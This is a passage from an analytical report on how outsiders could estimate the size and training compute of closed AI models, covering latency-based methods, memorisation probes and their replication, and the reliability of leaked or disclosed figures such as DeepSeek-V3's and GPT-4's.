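Tests of the method covered 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. The average error in width was 23% overall and 9% for MoE models. Four width estimates were exactly right, while those for the hardest dense models were off by 49% to 64%. For models above 3 billion parameters, the average errors in depth and parameter count were within about 53%, but only when the method was given the true width. When it used its own width estimate, the average errors for larger models were about 40% for width, 25% for depth and 65% for parameter count. An underestimate of 65% would make a model look about a third of its real size.

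A rival would probably do worse than the researchers. To estimate parameter counts, the researchers assumed they knew the vocabulary size, an assumption that matters little, and took each model's internal proportions from a registry where they could. They also timed requests one at a time on a single dedicated chip. The average error stayed at about 50% when they moved between two types of Nvidia chip, but they have not tested the method on commercial services, which have queues and shared hardware.

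The NightVision experiments did not include any closed frontier model. The largest model tested is about a sixtieth of GPT-4's reported size, and none had a width above 4,096. The number of requests grows slightly faster than the width. At the largest budget, NightVision sends 20,000 prompts a million times each and uses about 800 billion tokens, which would cost $4 million at $5 per million tokens. A frontier developer could afford this, but its rival would surely notice 20 billion requests of random characters.

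### Epoch AI's latency study

Epoch AI did time closed frontier models, though to learn how they handle long prompts and not to estimate their size. OpenAI charges double for input once a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate at any length. To see whether the models differed in speed as well, the researchers sent prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens, taken mostly from old books, and asked for a one-word reply with reasoning switched off. They fitted the time to first token with

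time = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt length in millions of tokens. A clearly positive γ means that each additional token adds more delay than the one before.

| Model | γ | 95% interval from a second fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8.0 | 6.8 to 9.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.4 | 9.0 to 13.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.6 | 8.6 to 16.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.2 | −1.2 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.6 | −6.3 to 9.7 |

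For the OpenAI models, the wait clearly curves upwards with length. At 850,000 tokens, the squared term accounts for about half of Terra's fitted wait of 11 seconds. Sonnet 5's wait grows almost linearly, by about 0.13 seconds per 10,000 tokens. Two other ways of treating network and queueing delays gave the same pattern for these models. The Opus 5 measurements are much noisier. Their best fit is nearly straight, but the interval is wide enough to include Terra's curvature, and Epoch AI calls the result inconclusive.

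Epoch AI infers that Anthropic relies much less on standard (full) attention. Several open models already do, including Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, which use it in only one of every four layers and so cut the squared term to a quarter.

This is a design choice that has little to do with size, so it can throw off NightVision's depth estimate. NightVision treats curvature as a sign of depth, so a model with full attention in a quarter of its layers would look a quarter as deep as it is. NightVision had to handle Qwen3.5 separately for this reason. Its equation would give Sonnet 5 a depth of about zero.

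Epoch AI found that γ was 59% lower for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol than for GPT-6 Sol. If both had the same width and ran on the same hardware, NightVision's equation would imply that the newer model had 59% fewer layers. But a model with that many fewer layers should also respond faster to short prompts, and GPT-6.1 Sol was 77% slower at 50,000 tokens. The lower γ more likely comes from a change in attention or in how OpenAI serves the model.

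The straight-line term doesn't reveal the model's size either. For Opus 5 it is about 20 seconds per million tokens, or 50,000 tokens a second. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with 100 billion active parameters would need about ten H100 chips running at peak speed to reach that rate. A model with a trillion active parameters would need about a hundred chips, and Anthropic could supply either number.

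### Architecture and training compute

Suppose a rival has trained a dense model with 120 layers and a width of 16,384 on 40 trillion tokens. The model has about 387 billion parameters, and training it took 9.3e25 FLOP, just within the hypothetical limit of 1e26. An outsider who overestimated the width by 23%, but got everything else right, would calculate 1.4e26 and allege a breach. They would not make this mistake if they had the exact width, which researchers could obtain for some models through their APIs in 2024. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should keep such API access open so that customers could check what they were being sold. The parties to a training limit could agree to restore it for one another, which would cost far less than using NightVision.

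Even exact values for width and depth would leave an MoE model's active parameter count uncertain, and they don't show how many tokens any model was trained on. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B and Hugging Face's SmolLM3-3B both have 36 layers and a width of 2,048. IBM kept width and depth unchanged in its 8-billion-parameter Granite models from version 3.0 to 3.3. An outsider who knew only these dimensions could not tell the two 3B models apart, distinguish one Granite version from another, or say how much training each had received.

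If a new release is wider than its predecessor, and the extra width is not a decoy, the developer has almost certainly pretrained a new base model instead of continuing to train the old one. Full outputs would also allow a finer comparison, because the directions in which a model's scores vary act as a fingerprint. Finlayson and colleagues showed that this fingerprint differs even between successive snapshots of the same training run. An unchanged fingerprint rules out full retraining, but a changed one could come from modest fine-tuning or a completely new run.

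## Estimating model size from memorised facts and texts

An MoE model's width and depth don't reveal how many experts it has, but those experts hold much of what the model memorised in training. Models with more total parameters can usually recall more obscure facts and recite more of a famous book. An outsider can test both through an ordinary API, without log probabilities or precise timing. In 2026, two researchers used these tests to estimate the sizes of closed models, one using facts and the other using texts.

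### Bits per parameter

A model has to store the founding year of a small town because it can't work the year out from a general rule, as it can when it adds two numbers it has never seen together. In information theory, picking one of n equally likely answers takes log₂(n) bits. If the town could date from any of 500 years, its founding year takes about 9 bits.

In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how many bits a model can hold. They trained models on synthetic facts, so they knew how much information the training data contained. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes one version of the test. A program writes a short biography of each imaginary person, drawing the details at random from about 210 trillion possible combinations, or 47.6 bits per person. After training, the researchers check which details the model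 can reproduce, add up the bits and divide by the number of parameters.

*Physics of Language Models* estimated that a model can store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even when each parameter takes up only 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 1 billion parameters could hold the details of about 42 million imaginary people. Morris and colleagues later estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter.

This gives a lower bound on size. If a model has stored F bits of facts and can hold b bits per parameter, then

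N ≥ F / b

Here N is the total number of parameters, since a fact can be stored in any expert. The bound is almost useless when applied directly, because nobody can test a model on everything it knows. For example, a test of 1,400 founding years covers about 12,600 bits, which 6,300 parameters could store at 2 bits per parameter.

Practical estimates rely on the tendency of larger models to memorise rarer facts. A few facts appear on the web very often, but most appear rarely. If a model knows many of the rare facts in a small sample, it probably knows a great many others like them. Because this is only a tendency, an estimate based on it can be too high or too low.

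### Incompressible Knowledge Probes

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026), first published in April and later revised, estimates a model's size from the facts it has memorised. Li is chief scientist of Pine AI, a company that makes an AI assistant. His test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. For example, a model must give the capital of Norway in the first tier, the composer of the Enigma Variations in the second, the founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine, in the fifth, and the country that contains a mountain called Tadekho Hill in the seventh.

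Each question's tier depended on which of six models could answer it. The models, ordered from weakest to strongest, ranged from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question went into the third tier if the third model answered it correctly and the second did not. Questions that none of the six could answer went into the seventh tier. Li leaves Gemini 3.1 Pro out of his size estimates because its answers determined which questions counted as hard.

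A model's score, A, is the share of correct answers, averaged over the seven tiers. Li plotted the scores of 93 open-weight models, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, against the logarithm of their total size. In the revised version, the best straight line is

A = 0.159 × log₁₀(N) + 0.242

with N in billions. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore scores about 16 percentage points higher. The line explains 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.91). To estimate the size of a closed model, Li solves the equation for N:

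N = 10^((A − 0.242) / 0.159)

GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%. Subtracting 0.242 from 0.826 and dividing by 0.159 gives 3.67, and 10 to the power of 3.67 is about 4,700, so the estimate is about 4,700 billion (4.7 trillion) parameters. Each extra percentage point in the score raises the estimate by 16%, and five extra points double it.

To measure the error, Li removed each open model in turn, refitted the line to the other 92 and estimated the size of the removed one. The median estimate was off by a factor of 1.48, and 72% were within a factor of 2. The 90% interval runs from the estimate divided by 3.2 to the estimate multiplied by 3.2, which for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters. This interval may be too narrow, because the line was fitted to hardly any models above 1 trillion parameters.

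For mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, total parameter count predicts the score better than active parameter count does (R² of 0.67 versus 0.41), as expected if facts are spread across all the experts. The score therefore estimates total parameters, and a rival checking a compute limit must still convert that estimate into active parameters.

### The replication

The April version estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread on Twitter. In *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*, LessWrong users Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis with Li's published code and found two problems that changed the results.

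The first was an undocumented floor on scores. The April version deducted a point for every wrong answer, so a model that guessed could end a tier below zero. A small model with 10% right answers and 90% wrong ones would score −0.8. According to the paper, such scores stayed negative, but the code replaced them with zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more and refuse less. Raising their scores flattened the line, so the same difference in score implied a much larger difference in size. Li later calculated that removing the floor cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 without reasoning from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion parameters.

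The second problem was bad questions. Sturb and LawrenceC flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4%) as ambiguous or wrong, mainly in the harder tiers. Of these, 86 were about computer scientists who share a name with another published researcher. One question asked for the highest peak in Bangladesh, and newer surveys had changed the answer.

With both corrections, the estimates for the top closed models fell from around 10 trillion parameters to around 1.5 trillion. The corrected line also fitted the open models less well, with R² falling from 0.917 to 0.815. The error factor rose from 3.0 to 5.7, so GPT-5.5 could have anywhere from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC took the lower estimates as evidence that the method depends too heavily on scoring choices, and did not present 1.5 trillion as the true figure. The fit was better with the floor, so the floor isn't obviously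 the worse rule, but the paper was clearly wrong to deny using it.

Li accepted the criticism in a reply under the post. He wrote that AI agents had generated the paper, code and dataset in about four days, that nobody had reviewed them, and that he had published knowing the work was premature. He recalculated the estimates with and without the floor, with penalties of zero, half a point and one point, and with the line fitted to all open models or only to MoE models. Across these settings, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He had originally picked the settings that gave the highest R² on open models. He concluded that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed ones.

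The revised paper drops the penalty, which makes the floor irrelevant, and removes 89 flawed questions. It also reports intervals for closed models. The table compares the three sets of estimates, in trillions of parameters:

| Model | Li, April | Sturb and LawrenceC | Li, revised | Published size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 | 1.5 | 4.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | none |
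| GPT-5 | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.0 | none |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.1 | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

All three versions give similar estimates for DeepSeek-V3, which lies well inside the range of known models, but they diverge for the largest models, where a rival would most need an answer. Dropping the penalty is reasonable because it leaves fewer settings to adjust, but it doesn't make the estimate for GPT-5.5 more certain. With other penalties and floors, the revised data give between 1 and 4.9 trillion parameters for that model.

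The more general findings held up better. Scores rise with the logarithm of size under every scoring rule, though the fit is looser under some. Total size still predicts recall better than active size, but Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the R² values make the difference look larger than it is. In the April version, the median error for held-out MoE models was a factor of 1.49 using total parameters and 1.69 using active ones.

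At a given size, newer models don't recall noticeably more obscure facts than older ones. This is the most important finding for a training limit, and it held up in every check they made. Li found that scores at a given size rose by about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, but by 0.13 points a month on his own questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Better training methods let a small model reason like an older, larger one, but they have done little to help it store more facts. Recall can therefore help a rival tell a larger model from a better-trained one. It is an imperfect guide, because at the upper end of Li's 95% interval, 0.33 points a month, a model released a year later would look about 1.8 times as large as an older model of the same size.

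### Completing famous texts

Nikolić measures memorisation using famous texts instead of facts. He gives a model a few consecutive words from a text such as *Alice in Wonderland* and asks for the next word. Almost every developer's training data should contain such texts many times, so differences in recall should mostly reflect model size. He found that models from different developers largely agree on which texts are easiest to complete, which supports this reasoning.

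The test uses 37 texts, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the United States Constitution, and fragments of six lengths from 4 to 24 words. For each text and length, Nikolić samples 100 positions and asks the model for the next word, phrasing the request in five ways. A position counts as correct if the model gives the right word for any of the five. He also tests four obscure recent works to see how well the model predicts text it has probably not memorised. The full test takes 123,000 queries per model.

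For every text and length, he records the model's accuracy and its lead over its accuracy on the obscure works. This produces 444 numbers per model. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of these numbers that varies most between models. Calling that sum z, he fitted a curve to 19 open dense models with 8 to 405 billion parameters:

N = 41.18 × e^(0.62z)

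where N is again in billions. The fit has an R² of 0.95. When Nikolić held out each model in turn, every estimate was within a factor of 2 of the true size. That is a better record than Li's, but on far fewer models, and some of them are close relatives. The two largest, Hermes 3 and Hermes 4, are both fine-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so holding one out still left the other in the fit. Li's line does badly on the same pair, giving 22 billion parameters for Hermes 3 and 58 billion for Hermes 4.

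A second test compares two models directly. For each text, it calculates the first model's average lead in accuracy over the second. If neither model were better, each lead would be as likely to be negative as positive, so the test flips the signs of the leads in many combinations and checks how often the total is at least as high as the real one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the test classifies the first model as larger. Among the dense models, about 90% of these classifications were correct.

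MoE models don't fit the dense curve, so Nikolić claims only a lower bound on their total size. The bound is the higher of two numbers, half the curve's estimate and the size of the largest dense model that the MoE model beats in a direct comparison. He reports that none of the bounds for 16 open MoE models exceeded the true size, but they ranged from 11% to 86% of it. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro has 1 trillion parameters and a bound of only 111 billion.

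The 86% figure is probably wrong. It is for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B, which has a bound of 151 billion parameters. Nikolić's table lists the model at 176 billion, which is just 8 times 22 billion. But Microsoft built it on Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, whose experts share some parameters, and Li lists Mixtral at 141 billion. If the two models are the same size, the bound is 7% too high. That error is small, but it would mean the method gave a correct bound in 15 of 16 cases.

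For closed models, the bounds include 433 billion for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-5.4. The next table sets some of them beside Nikolić's estimates before halving and the estimates from Li's revised line, all in billions and all without reasoning:

| Model | Nikolić, lower bound | Nikolić, before halving | Li, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 | 866 | 1,300 |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 | 163 | 1,100 |
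| GPT-4.1 | 111 | 122 | 2,200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 405 | 572 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49 | 99 | 28 |

The two methods roughly agree on Opus 4.6, but Li's estimates for the OpenAI models are 7 to 18 times higher than Nikolić's. For Sonnet 4, Li's estimate is less than an eighth of Nikolić's lower bound. At least one method must be badly wrong for each model where they disagree this much.

Nikolić suggests that OpenAI has stopped increasing the size of its models, since GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have the same lower bound. But equal lower bounds don't imply equal sizes, and OpenAI's post-training might also have made its models worse at continuing a text word for word. Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6 share a bound of 405 billion parameters because no larger dense model was available for comparison.

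### What distorts the estimates

Sonnet 4's low score on Li's questions mostly comes from refusals. It declined to answer 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, compared with 15% for its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Overall, Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%. On Li's line, these scores correspond to 49 billion and 1.1 trillion parameters, but Anthropic is very unlikely to have made the newer model 22 times smaller. The estimates for the Opus models also fall, from 1.3 trillion parameters for Opus 4.6 to 236 billion for Opus 4.8, while their refusals increase.

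Models that always guess look larger when the scoring rule doesn't penalise wrong answers. With no penalty, Li estimates GPT-4.1, which almost never admits ignorance, at 2.2 trillion parameters and Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. With a one-point penalty and the floor restored, both estimates are 1.2 trillion, so a fourfold difference in estimated size can come from a difference in willingness to guess.

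Reasoning before answering has a smaller effect on most models. In 30 comparisons of a model with and without reasoning, it raised scores by 2.3 points on average, which increases the estimated size by about 40%. Individual changes ranged from −11 to +17 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, was estimated at 181 billion without reasoning and 2.2 trillion with it. Nikolić requires reasoning to be off because a model could otherwise work out the right word, so he couldn't test Google's Gemini Pro or OpenAI's o-series. Web search would distort either test more, because the model could look up the answer.

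Training data can also shift the estimate. A developer that trains mainly on synthetic text, written by other models to teach reasoning, may leave out the obscure facts that Li asks about, which would make the model look smaller than it is. The evidence for this is mixed so far. Microsoft trained phi-4 largely on synthetic text, and Li's line puts it at 16 billion parameters, close to its actual 15 billion. But the line puts phi-3-mini, from the same series, at half its real size. Larger models could be affected more if developers decide that rare facts waste capacity.

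Other choices about data make a model look larger. *Physics of Language Models* reports that starting each training document with its source website's name significantly increases how much a model can store. Longer training also affects storage. A developer might do either for ordinary reasons and produce a model that seems larger than the agreement allows.

Distillation could in theory have the same effect, if a small model picked up rare facts from a large one. DeepSeek provided a limited test by fine-tuning smaller models on the outputs of R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Li's line gives an estimate of 119 billion parameters for DeepSeek's version of Llama 70B, close to the 113 billion for Meta's own Llama 3.3 70B. The estimate for the version based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is only 16 billion. Neither model seems to have gained the apparent size of its teacher, though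 this was fine-tuning and not a full training run.

A developer could also suppress recall on purpose. Missing about one more question in twenty is enough to make a model look half its real size on Li's line. The developer could train the model to say "I don't know" more often, as some developers already do to reduce invented answers, and a rival could not tell whether the aim was to hide the model's size. Li can generate a new set of questions within hours, but that wouldn't help much because a general tendency to refuse would carry over to them.

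A developer could use the same trick with famous texts by blocking attempts to continue them or training the model to forget them, and could give copyright as the reason. Nikolić assumes that nobody is trying to hide a model's size, and doesn't claim that his method works if someone is. A rival could switch to texts the developer hadn't thought to remove, but each one would have to be famous enough to appear often in everyone's training data.

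### Lower bounds as evidence

Most of these distortions make a model look smaller than it is. Refusals, filters and forgotten texts hide knowledge that the model may still hold, but it is hard to make a model recall thousands of obscure facts without enough parameters to store them. High recall is therefore better evidence that a model is large than low recall is that it is small.

Suppose a rival calculates, from a training limit and its own assumptions about design and training data, that a compliant model can have at most 200 billion parameters in total. Nikolić gives Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 a lower bound of 405 billion. The rival could use this to support an accusation even without knowing the true figure, which is 1 trillion. MiMo-V2-Pro also has 1 trillion parameters, five times the 200 billion maximum, but its lower bound of 111 billion would not be evidence of a breach. A lower bound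 below the maximum therefore can't show that a developer complied.

An accusation also requires a correct lower bound, which neither method guarantees. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score without reasoning gives an estimate of 1.5 trillion on Li's line. Even after dividing by the error factor of 3.2, a rival would conclude that the model had at least 480 billion. If the agreement allowed 400 billion, the rival would falsely accuse DeepSeek over a model well within the limit. Such errors should be uncommon, since only about one model in twenty should fall below its 90% interval. But a rival that checks every new release from several developers would eventually make one.

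Agreement between the two methods would make a false accusation less likely, because they use different material and refusals affect them differently. For Claude Opus 4.6, the lower end of Li's interval is about 400 billion parameters and Nikolić's bound is 433 billion, so the claim that the model has at least 400 billion parameters in total is reasonably well supported. For GPT-5.4, the figures are 334 billion and 111 billion, so both methods support a minimum of only 111 billion.

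## Leaked and disclosed figures

One accurate figure from inside a company would be more useful than any of these estimates. Developers publish some figures, and other figures come out through executives, research papers and leaked documents. Before relying on a figure, a rival has to ask how its source could have known it and how much of it an outsider can check.

| Kind of source | What an outsider can check |
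|---|---|
| Open weights | The parameter count, by counting |
| Technical report | Whether the stated tokens, chip hours and model size fit together |
| Executive's remark | Whether the speaker was in a position to know |
| Number in a research paper | Whether the researchers had inside access or copied it |
| Press leak | Whether the company confirms the document, and what the document says |
| Rumour | Where it started, sometimes |

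Rumours and technical reports can both be right or wrong. But a rival that wants to accuse someone needs evidence that others will accept, and only open weights allow a measurement.

Outsiders can estimate by counting how many parameters are active per token in DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* explains that the model's public configuration file lists 58 layers with 256 routed experts each, and that each expert has three matrices of 2,048 × 7,168 numbers. The routed experts therefore hold about 654 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters. The remaining 17 billion or so are used for every token. Each token also goes through 8 of the 256 routed experts in each layer, which adds about 20 billion. The sum agrees with the 37 billion active parameters that DeepSeek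 states.

A model's parameter total depends on which components are counted. Willison gives the total as 685 billion in *DeepSeek v3*, because the published files include an extra 14-billion-parameter module that learns to predict one token further ahead.

### Testing DeepSeek-V3's figures

In its technical report, DeepSeek states that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Outsiders can't count either number, but they can test whether the two are compatible. The 6ND rule gives the compute that the training required:

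6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3e24 FLOP

An H800 peaks at about 988 trillion FLOP a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so the most the chips could have done in that time is

2.788 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 988 trillion = 9.9e24 FLOP

Dividing the computation DeepSeek's training required by the most its chips could have done in the reported hours gives a utilisation of 33%. A result of 90% would have been implausible, because chips lose a lot of time waiting for data and for one another. A result of 5% would have meant that DeepSeek wasted nearly all its chip time or used it for something it didn't mention. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also comes out at 33%, based on Willison's figures of 30.84 million chip hours and 15 trillion tokens and the peak speed of the H100, which is the same as the H800's.

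Five months later, DeepSeek's hardware paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reported that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that rate, processing 14.8 trillion tokens takes 54 days, or 2.67 million chip hours. That leaves about 120,000 of the original 2.788 million chip hours for the stages after pretraining.

The hardware paper reports utilisation of 44% or 39%, both above 33%, because both figures include the attention calculations that the 6ND rule leaves out. The 44% figure counts comparisons of each token with every other token in the text, while the 39% figure counts only comparisons with earlier tokens, about half as many. These percentages correspond to 432 and 385 trillion operations per second per chip. The difference of 47 trillion is half the attention work included in the 44% figure, so subtracting it again from 385 trillion removes attention altogether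 and leaves 338 trillion. This is close to the 342 trillion that the 6ND rule gives when applied to the daily token count.

Carelessly invented numbers would probably have failed one of these tests. But DeepSeek wrote both papers, and developers normally calculate such operation counts from the model's known design and its measured token speed. The close match therefore confirms that DeepSeek's arithmetic is right, but not that it reported its figures honestly.

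The 33% also depends on which peak speed one uses. DeepSeek did much of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chips run twice as fast, and utilisation was only 17% when measured against that peak. Epoch AI got 23% because it assumed a slower version of the H800 than the one in the hardware paper. It attributed the low utilisation to the heavy traffic between chips that MoE training causes, and found no evidence that DeepSeek was underreporting its costs. A calculation in *Artemium's Shortform* on LessWrong assumed 40% of the 8-bit peak. With the stated chip hours, that gives 5.6e24 FLOP, or 1.7 times the figure from parameters and tokens.

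A developer could exploit this uncertainty to lie. Suppose an agreement had capped training at 4e24 FLOP and DeepSeek had really used 20 trillion tokens. The run would have taken 4.4e24 FLOP, exceeding the cap, but the same chip hours would imply a utilisation of 45% of the 16-bit peak, which is still believable. DeepSeek could also have halved both the tokens and the hours in its report without changing the implied utilisation. The test detects only figures that contradict each other, so a developer could evade it by reporting false figures that are consistent.

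### The final run and the total

V3's chip hours come to $5.6 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumed for renting an H800. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) say in *DeepSeek Debates* that many people were wrong to take this as the cost of developing the model. They believe that DeepSeek has access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, which it shares with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it, and they estimate DeepSeek's total spending on servers at $1.6 billion.

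DeepSeek stated in its technical report that its cost figure covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments. heise online's *DeepSeek* quotes this caveat, and Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* added a note to the same effect after a reader pointed it out.

The two sides were counting different things, and which count matters depends on the agreement. For a limit on single training runs, the relevant figure is the 2.788 million GPU hours reported for V3, while for a limit on everything a developer trains in a year, it is the whole stock of chips. Patel and colleagues think about 20,000 of DeepSeek's chips are H100s and H800s. At 33% utilisation, those alone could perform about 2e26 FLOP in a year, some 60 times what V3 needed. DeepSeek and High-Flyer also use the chips for trading and for serving customers, so the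 real training total must be lower, but V3's figures don't show how much lower.

When DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model it built on V3, it didn't disclose the compute. Patel and colleagues think it left the figure out deliberately, because the figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than it let on. Epoch AI estimated that the main stage of reinforcement learning took 6.1e23 FLOP, using the number of training steps and the length of the answers from the R1 paper and the batch sizes from DeepSeek's earlier work. It put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million. In September 2025, DeepSeek published a version of the R1 paper in *Nature* that gave the cost as $294,000. Outsiders can't verify that figure, but it doesn't support the suspicion that DeepSeek had been hiding a very large one.

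### GPT-4, Microsoft's papers and Elon Musk

The unconfirmed figure of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 dates to the summer of 2023. In June, the programmer George Hotz said on a podcast that GPT-4 consisted of eight models with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. In July, SemiAnalysis published a much more detailed account. It described a model with about 1.8 trillion parameters in 16 experts, with about 280 billion active, and a training run on 13 trillion tokens that used 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days.

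These numbers pass the same test as DeepSeek's. The 6ND rule gives 2.2e25 FLOP, and the chips could have done about 6.4e25 at their 16-bit peak, so the utilisation is 34%. The source could have calculated one figure from the others, which weakens this evidence. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI's best model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia may have known this as OpenAI's main chip supplier, or Huang may have repeated what he had read. The 1.8 trillion figure is still the best supported of the leaked sizes, because Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagreed about the number of experts and so probably didn't just copy from the same place.

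Papers by Microsoft researchers have twice seemed to reveal the sizes of OpenAI's models. In October 2023, a paper on a code-writing model called CodeFusion listed ChatGPT as having 20 billion parameters. Because of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, many readers took this for an accidental disclosure. The researchers then withdrew the paper and explained that they had taken the number from a Forbes article and had no direct knowledge of it.

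The other case is the medical paper Kellogg pointed to, which lists GPT-4o at 200 billion parameters. It also lists GPT-4 at 1.76 trillion, which is exactly Hotz's figure of eight times 220 billion, so the researchers probably took their numbers from public discussion.

In April 2026, Elon Musk, who runs Anthropic's competitor xAI, put Claude Sonnet at 1 trillion parameters and Claude Opus at 5 trillion. He has no obvious access to Anthropic's records, though he could have heard the numbers from engineers who had changed jobs. Li's first estimate for Opus 4.6 seemed to support Musk's figure, but the revised estimate is less than a third of the first.

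Musk is a more reliable source on his own company's models than on Claude. BestHub's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* reports that he put the Grok model then in production at 0.5 trillion parameters, and that the company planned to publish its weights by the end of the year. Once it does, anyone can check his figure by counting them. A correct figure for Grok wouldn't make his figures for Claude any more reliable, because he would have learned those in some other way.

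### The 10-trillion figure for Claude Mythos

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally left nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a publicly searchable data store, including a draft announcement of a model called Claude Mythos. The Fortune article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the draft described a new tier of model that was "larger and more intelligent than our Opus models" and would be more expensive. Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model and blamed human error for the leak. The article does not give a parameter count.

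Other websites soon reported that the model had 10 trillion parameters. Smith, in *Leaked Details Reveal Anthropic's 'Claude Mythos 5' as 10-Trillion Parameter Model*, attributes the number to the exposed files, but the article is labeled "AI-Generated" and "Single Source", and its source is a YouTube video from the channel WorldofAI. *Claude Mythos Leak Signals 10T Param Frontier*, a machine-written summary of what seems to be the same video, states the number as fact without citing a source. In *Anthropic Claude Mythos AI World’s Newest Obsession a 10-Trillion Parameter*, AInauten found the claim on another site, Geeky Gadgets, and warned that no announcement or technical paper supported it. But AInauten overstated its case by writing that Anthropic had made no public statement about any such model.

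These sources lead to no document that contains the number. Someone may have turned "larger than Opus" into a figure. Anthropic didn't settle the matter when it released Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Claude Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed.

Ten trillion parameters is not an absurd number, however. A LessWrong calculation in *My picture of the present in AI* starts from the computing power that leading AI companies had in late 2025. Chips drawing 300 megawatts, running for three months at 40% of their 8-bit peak, would perform about 1.3e27 FLOP. If the best ratio is 120 training tokens per active parameter, a developer with 1e27 FLOP should train a model with about 1.2 trillion active parameters, which would be reasonable for a model with at least 5 to 10 trillion parameters in total. The calculation shows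 that a company with Anthropic's resources could have trained a model of this size, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic did.

A rival can therefore conclude from the leak only that Mythos is larger than Opus, whose own size is uncertain. Mythos has more than 1.6 trillion parameters if Li's revised estimate for Opus 4.6 is right, and more than 5 trillion if Musk is right.

The draft was accurate about price, at least. Fable 5 went on sale at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 4.6. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, has since stated that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, which is more useful to a rival than the rumour. A rival without access to Mythos can test Fable instead, and knows not to count the two as separate training runs.

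### Reasons to mislead

Without a training limit, a developer can gain from publishing a number that is too high or too low. A high one impresses investors and may discourage smaller competitors. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* reports that Sam Altman put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than $100 million, and that Amodei spoke of models in training that would cost closer to $1 billion. Neither explained what the sum covered. A low number makes the developer look efficient, and in DeepSeek's case it also avoids questions about how the company obtained its chips under American export controls. Most developers of closed models publish no number, since doing so has little downside for them and gives competitors no information.

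A training limit would give a developer near the limit a strong reason to understate its figures. Its rivals would have a reason to overstate them, especially if they wanted an excuse to leave the agreement, so a remark like Musk's about Claude would be an accusation from an interested party. Leaks would also matter more, because an employee with a spreadsheet could prove a breach that no outside test would detect. The accused company would probably call the spreadsheet a forgery, and a rival could have forged it.

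The agreement could reduce these problems by making disclosure compulsory. Each signatory might have to state the active parameters, training tokens, chip hours and dates of every large run. Outsiders can infer nothing from a refusal to answer today, but a refusal would then be a breach. A cheating signatory would have to invent figures that fit one another and also fit what outsiders know about the model's speed and the company's data centres. That is harder than saying nothing, though DeepSeek's example shows that a consistent set of figures can still leave a lot uncertain.

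The EU's AI Act gives regulators a right to some of this information. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the 1e25 FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also keep documentation of the model's parameter count, training compute and training time, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Office has to keep this confidential, so rivals don't see it. In the United States, a 2023 executive order required reports on training runs above 1e26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

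A regulator could keep these figures confidential and still help enforce a training limit by telling the signatories only whether each model was under it. The signatories would have to trust the regulator, and the regulator would have to trust the developer unless it could check the documentation against the training records.

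## From model size to training compute

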